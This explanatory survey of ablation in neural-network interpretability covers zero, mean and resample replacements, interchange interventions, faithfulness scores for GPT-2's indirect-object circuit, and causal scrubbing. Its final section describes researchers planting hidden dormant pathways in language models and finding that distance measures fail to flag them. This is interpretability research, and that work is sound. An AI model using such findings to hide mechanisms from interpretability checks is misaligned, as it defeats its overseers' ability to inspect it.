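# Replacing removed units in neural network interpretability: constants, resampled values and affine functions of the units that stay

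## What it means to remove a unit, and why something must take its place

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how trained neural networks produce their outputs. One of its basic experiments is ablation, in which researchers switch off part of a network, run the network again and see how the output changes. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) compares ablation with lesion studies in neuroscience, where a behavioural deficit after damage to a brain region counts as evidence that the region helps to produce the behaviour. Unlike researchers who study lesions, those who ablate part of a network must choose a value to replace its output, because every later calculation that used the missing part still needs a number in that place. Researchers have used zeros, averages, values from other inputs, constants found by optimisation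 and, more recently, values computed from the parts of the network that remain. This choice can strongly affect the results of an experiment.

### Activations, units and the forward pass

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a series of calculations. In a feedforward network, the simplest design, these calculations are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and a constant called its bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. ReLU, a common choice, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed. A run from input to output is called a forward pass, and the number a neuron produces during that run is its activation on that input. A network that classifies inputs ends with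 one score per class, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Transformers, the design behind today's language models, have more kinds of parts. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and blocks of neurons process each position separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream, a running vector that later parts take as input. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) include single neurons, attention heads, whole layers and directions in activation space (weighted combinations of many neurons) among the parts one could remove. Here, "unit" covers all of these and means any part of a network whose output an experimenter can overwrite without changing the weights.

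Suppose a later neuron computes 5u + 2v − 1 from two units u and v, before its nonlinear function. Erasing the term 5u leaves 2v − 1, which is what the neuron computes when u equals 0. Removing u this way is therefore the same as setting it to 0, which is only one of the values it could be given. If u is normally around 3, training fitted the −1, and everything after the neuron, to a usual contribution of about 15 from u. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) makes the general point for transformers that a component's output has no null value, so an ablation must write something in its place. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zeros in its main experiments, but acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value for the model and repeats those experiments with averages as a check.

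### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Let u be 2 on half of the inputs and 4 on the other half. Zero ablation sets u to 0 on every input. Mean ablation sets it to its average over some reference dataset, here 3, a value u never takes. Resample ablation draws another input at random and uses u's value there, so u becomes 2 or 4 with equal probability, whatever the current input is.

In Li and Janson's notation, M(x, a) is the model's output on input x when the experimenter has set the unit to a, and A(x) is the value the unit would have taken without intervention. Zero ablation computes M(x, 0). Mean ablation computes M(x, E[A(X′)]), where E denotes an average over inputs X′ from the dataset, and resample ablation computes M(x, A(X′)) for a single X′ drawn independently of x. In all three, the replacement carries no information about x, which Li and Janson call "total ablation". Another technique,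 adding random noise to the unit's own value, is only partial ablation because some of the original signal remains.

The definitions leave several choices to the experimenter. A mean depends on its dataset. If u had been 2 on nine inputs out of ten, the replacement would be 2.2. Some researchers average over ordinary training data, others over altered versions of the prompts they are studying. Resampling can draw on any input or only on an altered partner of the current one, and in the second case the replacement may still contain information about x. Terms also vary. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) uses "activation patching" and "resample ablation" interchangeably, while noting that patching generally means editing an activation to some other value and ablation suggests deleting it. The same paper lists choices beyond the replacement value, including how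 finely to divide the model into components and at which positions in the text to intervene. Two papers that both report "ablating a head" may therefore have done quite different things, and researchers still disagree about which of the basic replacements is the fairest test.

### The network as a causal model

The study of causation provides more exact language for this. As Geiger and colleagues define it, a deterministic causal model consists of a set of variables and, for each variable, a mechanism, which is a function that computes its value from the values of the others. A neural network fits this definition. Its variables are the input, the activations and the output, and its mechanisms are the calculations in each layer. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁) and Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are hidden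 layers and Y is the output. The value of X determines all the other values, so the only randomness comes from the experimenter's sampling of inputs and interventions.

This causal model only defines what it means to change one step of a computation and let the remaining steps run. Asiaee (2026) stresses in *Causal Mechanism Reduction* that calling it causal does not imply that the network has discovered causes in the outside world. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and set every variable in the network exactly, an advantage over causal research on economies or the weather.

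An intervention replaces one or more mechanisms. Geiger and colleagues give a two-variable example in which X is a digit from 0 to 9 and Y is true when X is greater than 5. A hard intervention fixes Y to a constant, such as "true", so X no longer affects it. A soft intervention gives Y a new function, such as "true when X is at most 5", so Y still depends on X, but differently. A constant is a function, so every hard intervention is also a soft one.

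Zero and mean ablation are hard interventions. So is resample ablation on any single run, although its constant changes from run to run. For an example of a soft intervention on u, suppose that a neighbouring unit v in the same layer is 1 whenever u is 2, and 3 whenever u is 4. Replacing u's own mechanism with the rule u = 1 + v then gives the right value on every ordinary input. This is an affine replacement, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum of units that stay. It is not a total ablation in Li and Janson's sense, because v still carries information about the input.

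### What researchers ablate for

Most ablation experiments measure the importance of a unit. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes an early example from 2019. Michel and colleagues zeroed attention heads in the language model BERT, which has 144 of them, and found that most contributed very little to performance. Li and Janson define importance as the loss in performance when a unit is removed, and they measure performance by how closely the predictions match those of the intact model. Measuring performance against the correct answers gives a different quantity, because removing a unit that steers the model towards a mistake would improve the score, even though the unit matters to the model's behaviour.

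A second use is testing a proposed circuit, a small set of units that a researcher believes is enough to produce a given behaviour. The researcher keeps the circuit and ablates everything else. The replacement values matter far more here because they make up most of what the surviving units receive. Oskin tested this on a small language model with the GPT-2 architecture, starting from the components that seemed to drive each prediction. Removing those components changed the prediction in 81 percent of cases with zeros, 74 percent with means and 75 percent with resampled values, so the choice of replacement made little difference. When Oskin kept those components and replaced all the others, the prediction survived in 33 percent of cases with zeros, 5 percent with means and 3 percent with resampled values. Zeros alone would therefore make the circuit look much better. Oskin attributes the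 higher figure to a side effect of zeroing the rest of the network, which also removes outputs that count against the predicted token, and these make up most of what the model writes at a position.

Researchers may also want to keep the smaller network. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) does this with language models, and found that reaching the same performance required keeping more components with zero ablation than with mean ablation. A constant replacement adds no computation, because it can be absorbed into the biases of the units that receive it. If u is always 3, a neuron that computes 5u + 2v − 1 computes 2v + 14, and the engineer can delete u from the network. The replacement values, which are temporary in an experiment, then become a permanent part of the reduced network.

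These uses support different kinds of conclusion. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee separates claims about a component's effect, which concern only the original network, from claims about a reduction's fidelity, which are claims that a second, simpler model behaves like the first. (Tests of whole circuits can support either kind of claim, depending on the score.) Fidelity in this sense means that the two models respond alike to ordinary inputs and also when corresponding internal parts are manipulated. Checking the second condition requires another kind of intervention.

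### Interchange interventions and interchange agreement

In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs a network on one input, the base, and overwrites some activations with the values they take on another input, the source. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) describe activation patching the same way in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* and build all their interventions from it. For a single unit, the operation is the same as resample ablation, but the purpose is different. To test a reduced model, the researcher makes the same swap in the original and reduced models, using only units that both have, and compares the results.

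In the earlier example with u and v, suppose the original network answers "yes" when u + v is greater than 4.5. On input A, u is 2 and v is 1. On input B, u is 4 and v is 3. The reduced model holds u at its mean of 3 and keeps v. Without intervention, both models answer "no" on A and "yes" on B. Swapping v between the inputs gives four possible runs.

| Base input | v comes from | Original | Reduced model | Same answer? |
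|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 2 + 1 = 3, no | 3 + 1 = 4, no | yes |
| A | B | 2 + 3 = 5, yes | 3 + 3 = 6, yes | yes |
| B | A | 4 + 1 = 5, yes | 3 + 1 = 4, no | no |
| B | B | 4 + 3 = 7, yes | 3 + 3 = 6, yes | yes |

The models produce the same output in three of the four runs, so their interchange agreement is 0.75. The swap with base B reveals a weakness in the reduced model that does not appear on ordinary inputs. A high u can no longer make up for a low v, as it can in the original.

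Geiger and colleagues define the measure, usually called interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), as the proportion of interchange interventions after which two models show the same input–output behaviour. "Agreement" is a safer word than "accuracy" because the calculation doesn't use correct answers, and two models that make the same mistake count as a match. If base and source are always the same input, the interventions change nothing and the measure is just the models' agreement on ordinary inputs, which is perfect in the example.

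Real networks have many units that both models share, so the researcher also needs a rule for choosing which to swap. A typical rule swaps each one independently with some probability. Asiaee remarks that changing this probability changes the claim under test. A probability of 0.1 alters the network's state mildly, while 0.5 alters it severely by replacing about half of the shared units at once. IIA scores obtained under different rules are therefore not comparable.

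### KL divergence

Interchange agreement registers only which class comes out on top. To compare whole sets of probabilities, researchers commonly use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For an original model with probabilities P and a changed model with probabilities Q, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ),

where the sum runs over the classes. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it grows quickly when Q gives very little probability to something that P considers likely.

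Suppose the original model gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the changed model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The KL divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.092 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Swapping the two models gives 0.105. Because the order matters, KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, and a careful report states which distribution comes first.

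Both models in this example rank the first class highest, so a measure of class agreement would show no difference between them. Two models can also have different top classes when the divergence between them is small. For example, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 against 0.49 and 0.51 give a divergence of only 0.0008.

### Activation shift and output shift

A replacement can disturb a network in two places. It can cause activation shift, where the internal activations take values, or combinations of values, that ordinary inputs do not produce. It can also cause output shift, where the final probabilities differ from those of the model chosen for comparison.

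Mean ablation of u can cause activation shift even though the mean, 3, lies between the ordinary values 2 and 4. Suppose two later neurons compute ReLU(u − 2) and ReLU(u − 3), and a further step subtracts twice the second from the first. The result is 0 when u is 2 and 2 − 2 = 0 when u is 4, but it is 1 when u is 3, so mean ablation produces a signal that no ordinary input does. Resampling avoids this problem because it only sets u to 2 or 4, but it can pair u = 4 with v = 1, a combination that never occurs on ordinary inputs. A neuron that computes u − v − 1 outputs 0 on every ordinary input but 2 on that pair.

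Such mismatches are hard to avoid, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show with a short geometric proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the ordinary activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius r, a patch can combine the first coordinate of a point at the disc's right edge, (r, 0), with the second coordinate of a point at its top, (0, r). The patched point, (r, r), lies r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. The argument extends to every shape except a box aligned with the axes, that is, to every case where one neuron's value limits what another's can be. Grant and colleagues also measured three common intervention methods and found that each moved activations further from the natural distribution than natural samples lie from one another.

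Whether this does any damage depends on how later layers process the activations. In the harmless cases that Grant and colleagues describe, the next weights multiply the unusual part of the activations by zero, so the output does not change. In the harmful cases, the unusual activations trigger pathways that are dormant on natural inputs, and the researcher may mistake the behaviour of those pathways for the network's normal mechanism. Li and Janson argue that this is a concern because such activations never occurred during training, so the network was never trained to make sensible predictions from them.

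Output shift can also occur without activation shift. If a researcher overwrites an entire layer of a feedforward network with its values on another input, the layer holds a combination of values that occurs naturally, but the network produces the output for the other input.

Any figure for output shift also depends on a baseline. One option is the model's normal run, meaning the intact network on the same input without intervention. Li and Janson rightly use this baseline to measure importance, because they want to know the effect of the ablation. The other option is the original model under the same intervention, which is usually better for judging a reduced model. In the table's third row, the original model's normal score on B is 7. After the swap, the original scores 5 and the reduced model scores 4. The reduced model is 3 below the normal run, but the swap accounts for 2 of that, because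 it also lowers the original's score by 2, and the reduction accounts for the other 1.

Comparing normal runs can also make a replacement look better than it is. The rule u = 1 + v reproduces the original exactly on inputs A and B, so the comparison shows no output shift. But with base B and v from A, the rule sets u to 2 and the score is 3, whereas the original scores 5 under the same swap. The mean replacement, which was wrong on both ordinary inputs, is closer here. Asiaee's experiments with affine replacement use the same-intervention baseline. They apply the same interchange interventions to the original and reduced networks and measure the KL divergence between their output probabilities.

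## Zero, mean and resampled values in a GPT-2 circuit

Much of the evidence on replacement values comes from a single circuit in GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. With 12 layers of 12 attention heads, the model is small enough for researchers to study head by head. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced one of its behaviours to 26 of these heads and tested the result with mean ablation. Later researchers repeated the test with other choices and got very different scores.

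### The task and the circuit

The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues call predicting this word indirect object identification, or IOI. They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. Their main score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a difference of d makes the correct name e^d times as probable as the other. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 Small averaged a logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to a probability ratio of about 35, and ranked the correct name above the other 99.3 percent of the time. The correct name's probability averaged only 49 percent, because many other words could also continue the sentence.

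The circuit works in three steps. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads read from the first "John" and write a signal that the name is repeated. At the end of the prompt, S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) use this signal to steer the next heads, the name movers, away from both occurrences of "John". The name movers then read from "Mary" and copy it to the output. In a separate test of the copying by Wang and colleagues, the name movers put an input name among their five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. Of the remaining heads, some supply the duplicate signal by another route, some lower the score of the name they read from, and some are backups that take over when an experimenter removes the name movers.

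Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. They ran the model on an IOI prompt, replaced one head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a version of the prompt with three unrelated names, and looked for large changes in the logit difference. This is a form of resampling, but they used averages to test the finished circuit.

### Averages over prompts with random names

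The test keeps the circuit and ablates the other heads. Wang and colleagues considered setting those heads' outputs to zero but found the results noisy. They suggest that later parts of the model may rely on a head's average output as if it were a bias.

They therefore replaced each head outside the circuit with its mean over a different set of prompts. These prompts use the same templates but contain three different names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name repeats, so no completion is correct. Researchers call this set the ABC distribution, after the pattern of names.

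The choice of prompts matters because an average removes what varies across them and keeps what they share. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts would have kept the information that a name is repeated, which is half the solution to the task. Averaging over ABC prompts removes that information. Both averages keep the information that the sentence needs a name next, since this is true of every prompt in both sets. Wang and colleagues also averaged within each template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another. They did not replace the blocks of neurons between the attention layers.

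With these choices, the circuit alone produced 87 percent of the full model's logit difference. That figure is a faithfulness score, which measures how much of a model's behaviour a circuit reproduces when the experimenter ablates the rest.

### How far the score moves

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, by Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders, examines how much such a score depends on the circuit and how much on the test. The paper lists six decisions that any ablation of a transformer circuit involves: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what value to insert, which token positions to ablate, whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. No two of the seven earlier studies it reviews made the same set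 of decisions.

They then varied three of these decisions for the IOI circuit.

The largest issue was whether to ablate nodes or edges. A node is a component such as a head, and an edge is the connection from one component to a later one. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, whereas ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes, so every connection between two heads in the circuit stayed intact, even those the circuit did not include. When Miller and colleagues ablated all the edges outside the circuit, the score rose substantially. With the circuit's own token positions, the median went well above 100 percent, meaning that the isolated circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the whole model does. They found this worrying because the edge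 test best represents the original hypothesis.

Values resampled from individual ABC prompts gave lower faithfulness than averages over those prompts, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position, instead of following the positions named in the circuit, also lowered faithfulness. Faithfulness rose steadily as the average covered more ABC prompts. Averaging over more prompts cancels out traces of their particular names, which may otherwise push the model towards a wrong answer.

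The result also depends on how the percentage is calculated. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then expressed the circuit's average as a percentage of the full model's. Another method is to compute a percentage for each prompt and average those. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, the first method gives 2/2.25, or 89 percent, while the second averages 75 and 200 percent to give 137.5 percent. The second method also gave substantially higher figures on the real data.

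Scores for individual prompts varied widely under every method. In the node-level test, the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prompts, was as wide as 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. These extreme values are probably not a serious concern, since the calculation divides by a number close to zero when the full model barely prefers one name. The wide interquartile range is harder to dismiss, because it means that an average near 87 percent partly reflects prompts where the circuit overshoots cancelling out prompts where it falls short. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting worst cases alongside averages for this reason.

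Two other circuits showed similar sensitivity. One completes the documentation of Python functions in a four-layer model. The other, in the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. In the sports task, mean ablation of the whole model left accuracy at about 33 percent, the rate expected from guessing among three sports. Resample ablation reduced it to 0 percent. The replacement values came from prompts about athletes in a different sport, so they carried a specific wrong answer, and the 0 percent reflects this misleading information rather than a lack of information.

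### Whether the ablation defines the task

Miller and colleagues think it is only partly possible to respond to these results by finding the correct method and discarding the other scores. A circuit specified as edges needs an edge test, and a circuit specified at certain positions needs a test at those positions. For the replacement value, they write that "the ablation partly determines the task" and argue that there is often no correct choice until the researcher has said what the circuit is supposed to do.

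The clearest evidence comes from a model whose algorithm is known in advance. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer. One such program outputs, at each position in a string, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the string y, x, z, x, w the answers are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. One edge runs from the input to an attention head, and the model uses it only for the position of each character. Positions are the same for every string, so resampling from another string replaces the position information with an identical copy and the edge appears unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys the information and makes the edge appear essential.

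Earlier researchers had used the circuit found with zero ablation as the ground truth for judging three automatic circuit-finding algorithms, all of which used or approximated resampling. The algorithms seemed to miss parts of the circuit. Miller and colleagues redefined the ground truth as the edges needed under resampling and adapted two of the algorithms to work with edges. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly, so the apparent errors had come from a mismatch between two definitions of the circuit.

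They apply the same reasoning to IOI. Researchers should use zeros if they want to include the machinery that determines that a name should come next. If they take that for granted and want to know how the model picks the right name, they should use averages over ABC prompts.

In online discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that a clear enough question already has a correct ablation. For example, someone who wants to reproduce a behaviour from scratch needs zeros. One of the paper's authors agreed and said that this was the point. Both accept that researchers should settle the question before choosing an ablation, and the experiments show that circuits are often published without a stated question.

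A second comment was that replacing units with their average over ordinary web text should have the same effect as replacing them with zeros in the IOI example, because most web text doesn't call for a name at that point. This seems right for information about names, but zeros would also remove constants that all text shares.

Another commenter suggested that mean and resample ablation both approximate a third procedure but take less compute. That procedure runs the model with many resampled values and averages the outputs. Inserting the mean can give a different result from averaging the outputs when the later layers are nonlinear. For example, the unit u from before is 2 or 4 with equal probability, and a later neuron might compute ReLU(u − 3). Inserting the mean, 3, gives ReLU(0) = 0, while inserting 2 and 4 in turn gives 0 and 1, which average 0.5. The paper's author replied that a single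 resampled value also pushes the model towards one particular wrong answer, which is a reason to prefer a mean. The sports result supports that reply for paired prompts, but the reply is a weaker argument when the experimenter draws from many inputs and averages the results.

### The case for resampling

The strongest advocates of resampling are the researchers at Redwood Research who published causal scrubbing, a test of circuit hypotheses, in 2022. They argue that if a part of a model doesn't matter for some behaviour, replacing its value with one it takes on another input shouldn't change that behaviour.

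Replacing activations with zeros or means tests something else, because both can produce activations that never occur naturally. This can make an irrelevant module look useful or harmful. Suppose a model predicts a number, and one of its modules has no bearing on a certain group of inputs. The module's mean activation is a value it never takes, so training never determined how later layers should respond to it, and they happen to add 1 to the prediction. If the model's predictions for this group are normally 2 too high, mean ablation raises the error to 3 and the module looks useful. If they are normally 2 too low, the error falls to 1 and the module looks harmful.

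The developers also object that a constant removes variation. A unit fixed at its mean acts as a bias, which may barely affect the model's output, for example because another unit compensates. A resampled unit still sends a changing signal, but one that is wrong for the current input, so resampling is more likely to reveal that the model depends on the unit.

Causal scrubbing uses resampling to test hypotheses about what a network's units do. For example, a network might receive two digits and answer "yes" when both are even. A researcher might propose that unit p encodes whether the first digit is even, that unit q encodes whether the second is, and that unit r is irrelevant.

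1. Draw a base input, say (4, 7). The correct answer is "no".
2. For p, draw a different input on which the hypothesis gives p the same meaning. The first digit must be even, so (8, 2) will do. Record p's activation there.
3. For q, draw an input whose second digit is odd, such as (3, 5), and record q's activation.
4. For r, draw any input at all, such as (6, 1), and record r's activation.
5. Run the rest of the network with these three activations and compute the loss against the answer for the base input.
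6. Repeat with many random draws and average the loss.

If the hypothesis is right, the average loss stays close to the original model's. If p also encodes whether the first digit is above 5, and the network uses that information, replacing p's value for 4 with its value for 8 will raise the loss. The usual score compares the loss after scrubbing with a baseline in which the experimenter shuffles the model's outputs so that they no longer match the inputs. With a loss of 1 for the original model, 5 for the shuffled baseline and 2 after scrubbing, the score is (5 − 2)/(5 − 1), or 75 percent.

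In a deeper network, one unit may affect the output by several routes. The procedure gives each route its own copy of the unit so that each copy can receive a different value. The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. Miller and colleagues note that this growth often makes the full procedure impractical, and they did not use it in their experiments.

### What independent draws do to correlations

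In the example, p, q and r received activations from three different inputs. The procedure preserves the relations specified in the hypothesis, since p and q still match the base input on which digits are even. It breaks all other relations, including any tendency for r to be high when p is high.

The effect of breaking a correlation follows from the formula for the variance of a sum,

Var(u + v) = Var(u) + Var(v) + 2 Cov(u, v),

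where the covariance, Cov(u, v), is positive when u and v tend to rise together. For a difference, u − v, the last term has a minus sign. When an experimenter resamples u and v independently, their covariance becomes zero while their individual variances stay the same.

In the earlier example, the pair (u, v) is either (2, 1) or (4, 3) on ordinary inputs. Each unit has a variance of 1, and their covariance is also 1. Their sum is 3 or 7, with a variance of 4, and their difference is always 1, with a variance of 0. Drawing the two values independently keeps each unit's own distribution the same, but produces (2, 1), (2, 3), (4, 1) and (4, 3) equally often, so the sum and the difference both have a variance of 2. A later neuron that reads the sum then receives an input that varies less than usual, and one that reads the difference receives an input that varies when it used to be constant.

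Weak positive correlations can greatly increase the variance of a sum over many units. If 100 units each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.1 with every other unit, their sum has a variance of 100 + 100 × 99 × 0.1 = 1,090. Resampling each unit independently removes the correlations and reduces this variance to 100, so the standard deviation of the sum falls by a factor of about 3.3.

An experimenter can avoid this among the removed units by taking all their values from the same input. The pairs (2, 1) and (4, 3) then stay together. By default, causal scrubbing uses one source input for irrelevant units that feed the same relevant unit, and separate inputs for those that feed different ones. Its developers consider other choices reasonable too, each corresponding to a slightly different hypothesis. Sampling every unit separately isn't well defined, because one can always rewrite a network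 as an equivalent one with different units.

Taking the removed units' values from the same other input does not preserve correlations between removed and retained units. If a removed unit u is set to a constant or to its value on another input, it cannot vary with a retained unit v. Every total ablation therefore breaks this correlation, and only a replacement that depends on the current input can preserve it.

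### Where zero and mean ablation agree

These arguments might suggest that every result obtained with zeros is suspect. Direct comparisons give a more mixed picture, and a short calculation shows when to expect agreement. Let a unit have mean μ and variance σ², and suppose that a later score changes in proportion to the unit, with a factor of 1. If the experimenter fixes the unit at a constant c, the average squared error in the score is

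E[(A − c)²] = σ² + (μ − c)².

Mean ablation sets c to μ and gives an error of σ². Zero ablation gives σ² + μ². Resampling from an independent input gives 2σ², because the original value and its replacement both vary. For u, with a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, the errors are 1 for mean ablation, 10 for zero ablation and 2 for resampling. If the mean were 0, zero and mean ablation would be the same. Real networks are not linear, so this calculation is only a guide, but it is a reason to check the unit's average activation.

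Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, observed the pattern in four transformers. Most of the attention neurons they examined had roughly symmetric distributions centred on zero, but some had two peaks, neither at zero. When they ablated a random half of the attention neurons in the language model Mistral 7B, accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1 percent to 49.7 percent with means, 48.0 percent with zeros and between 17.9 and 27.0 percent with resampled values. Setting each neuron to its most common value, which they call peak ablation, did slightly better than the mean, at 51.3 percent. Resampling did far worse than the factor of two in the calculation would suggest. One likely reason is that the replacement values came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, so they were often unnatural themselves.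 The ordering was different in the text model RoBERTa with 90 percent of the neurons ablated, where values from random tokens gave a lower loss than any of the constants.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. They gave seven language models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, covering 67 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they found the 1 percent of units that responded most differently to the two kinds of sentence. They ablated those units and measured how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. To check their results, they repeated the experiment with the units' values replaced by means, and correlated the accuracy drops from the two experiments.

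*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports a similar check for circuits in five models of about 2 to 4 billion parameters, using averages over altered versions of the prompts. The table gives both sets of correlations. The last two rows are for circuits made of units that recur in at least half of the examples.

| Study | Models | What was ablated | Correlation of accuracy drops, zero and mean |
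|---|---|---|---|
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek, Mistral | top 1% of units | 0.988 to 0.999 |
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | Gemma 3 | top 1% of units | 0.766 |
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | top 1% of units | 0.541 |
| *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* | Gemma 2, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 | heads and neuron blocks | 0.97 |
| *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* | Gemma 2, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 | single neurons | 0.80 to 0.86 |

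Kryvosheieva and colleagues attribute their results to the size of the mean activations. In the five models where zero and mean ablation agreed almost perfectly, the means were around 0.0001 or smaller, so the two methods inserted almost the same values. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 Small, the means often differed significantly from zero.

However, the high correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. As Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe the method, they computed one mean over all units in all layers instead of a separate mean for each unit. This pooled mean can be close to zero because positive and negative unit averages cancel. A unit that is normally around 3 would then be set to a value near 0 under both zero and mean ablation. The two ablations would agree because they are nearly identical, so the correlations are weak evidence of what would happen if each unit received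 its own average.

The choice between zeros and means also affected the control condition. Ablating the selected units with zeros lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for randomly chosen units. With means, the drops were 7.9 and 5.8 points, so the gap between selected and random units shrank from about 6 points to about 2. A correlation between accuracy drops for the selected units does not show this change. Most of it presumably came from Gemma and GPT-2 XL, since the two ablations hardly differed in the other five models.

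The check in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* is more informative because it uses separate means for each component and token position. The paper's conclusions held when these means replaced zeros. For one set of component-level circuits, the average measure of how much a task depends on its circuit rose from 0.56 with zeros to 0.59 with means. Some individual results changed more. For one set of neuron circuits in an instruction-tuned Llama model, the same measure fell from 0.49 to 0.36.

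Both studies removed a selected set of units and left the rest of the model running. Oskin also found that the choice of replacement made little difference in that situation. The IOI test instead replaces the heads outside the circuit, and in tests of that kind Oskin's results differed sharply between replacements. Zero and mean replacement may therefore give similar results about which parts matter but different results about whether those parts are enough.

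### Lost information and unfamiliar activations

Pochinkov and colleagues separate two ways that ablation harms a model. It removes the information that the unit carried, and it causes activation shift. Only the loss of information bears on what the unit does, but an ordinary ablation score combines both effects.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues made an early attempt to separate them in a 2019 paper on image classifiers, *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They studied methods for identifying the pixels a classifier relies on. The usual test of such methods is to delete those pixels and check whether accuracy falls. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in each image with the average colour, the accuracy of a standard classifier fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. New networks trained from scratch on images altered in the same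 way reached 63.53 percent. Most of the information needed for classification was therefore still present, though the original network could use almost none of it.

They named the procedure ROAR, for "remove and retrain", and used artificial data to show why retraining matters. Only 4 of the 16 features in the data were informative. They removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would if the informative features had been removed first, but with retraining it stayed level until they started removing the informative features.

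The comparison doesn't divide the original loss neatly into two parts, because a retrained network can learn to rely on pixels that the first network ignored. Some of its recovery therefore reflects redundancy in the images. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is no longer the one under study. This is a serious limitation when explaining a particular network, because retraining could replace the mechanism in question with a new one. The study does show that the loss without retraining can be large even when most of the useful information remains.

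### Measuring activation shift

Researchers who cannot retrain the model can try to measure how unusual the activations are. Grant and colleagues did this with the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. They compared three intervention methods: adding the average difference between two classes, reconstructing activations from a learned dictionary of features, and swapping directions selected by an optimiser.

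They found that this distance can change a great deal while behaviour hardly changes. In a small synthetic network, they trained swaps either for the correct output alone or for staying close to natural activations. The distance was 0.032 with the first method and 0.007 with the second, but the share of swaps that produced the intended output was nearly the same, at 99.7 percent and 99.9 percent. Swaps that moved activations further from natural ones tended to do worse on classes that their training had not included.

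The same paper gives a small example of a dormant pathway that produces the expected answer. A layer with four values feeds three neurons, and a positive total means class A. One of the neurons computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is 0 on every natural input of either class. To turn a class-B input into class A, the experimenter adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), which changes (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now answers A, but only because the normally silent neuron outputs 0.5 while the other two output 0. The experiment therefore appears to confirm that the added direction carries the class even though the answer came through a neuron that is inactive on natural inputs.

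Grant and colleagues left open how to tell such cases from harmless ones. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance can distinguish them. They added hidden pathways to four language models, ranging from GPT-2 Small to about 7 billion parameters. Each pathway contains units with a threshold set just above the highest value that any test prompt produces, so the pathway stays inactive on all of them and the model's answers do not change. An intervention can push activations over the threshold. Liu and Chen ran each of about 1.4 million interventions with the pathways on and then off to determine whether a correct answer depended on them.

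Each detection method's score is how often it rates a wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a legitimate one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the task of choosing "he" or "she", two standard measures of distance from natural activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46, and across both tasks they never exceeded 0.62. The successes that went through a planted pathway were often closer to natural activations than the legitimate ones. Distance at the point of intervention is therefore a poor guide to whether the intervention is misleading.

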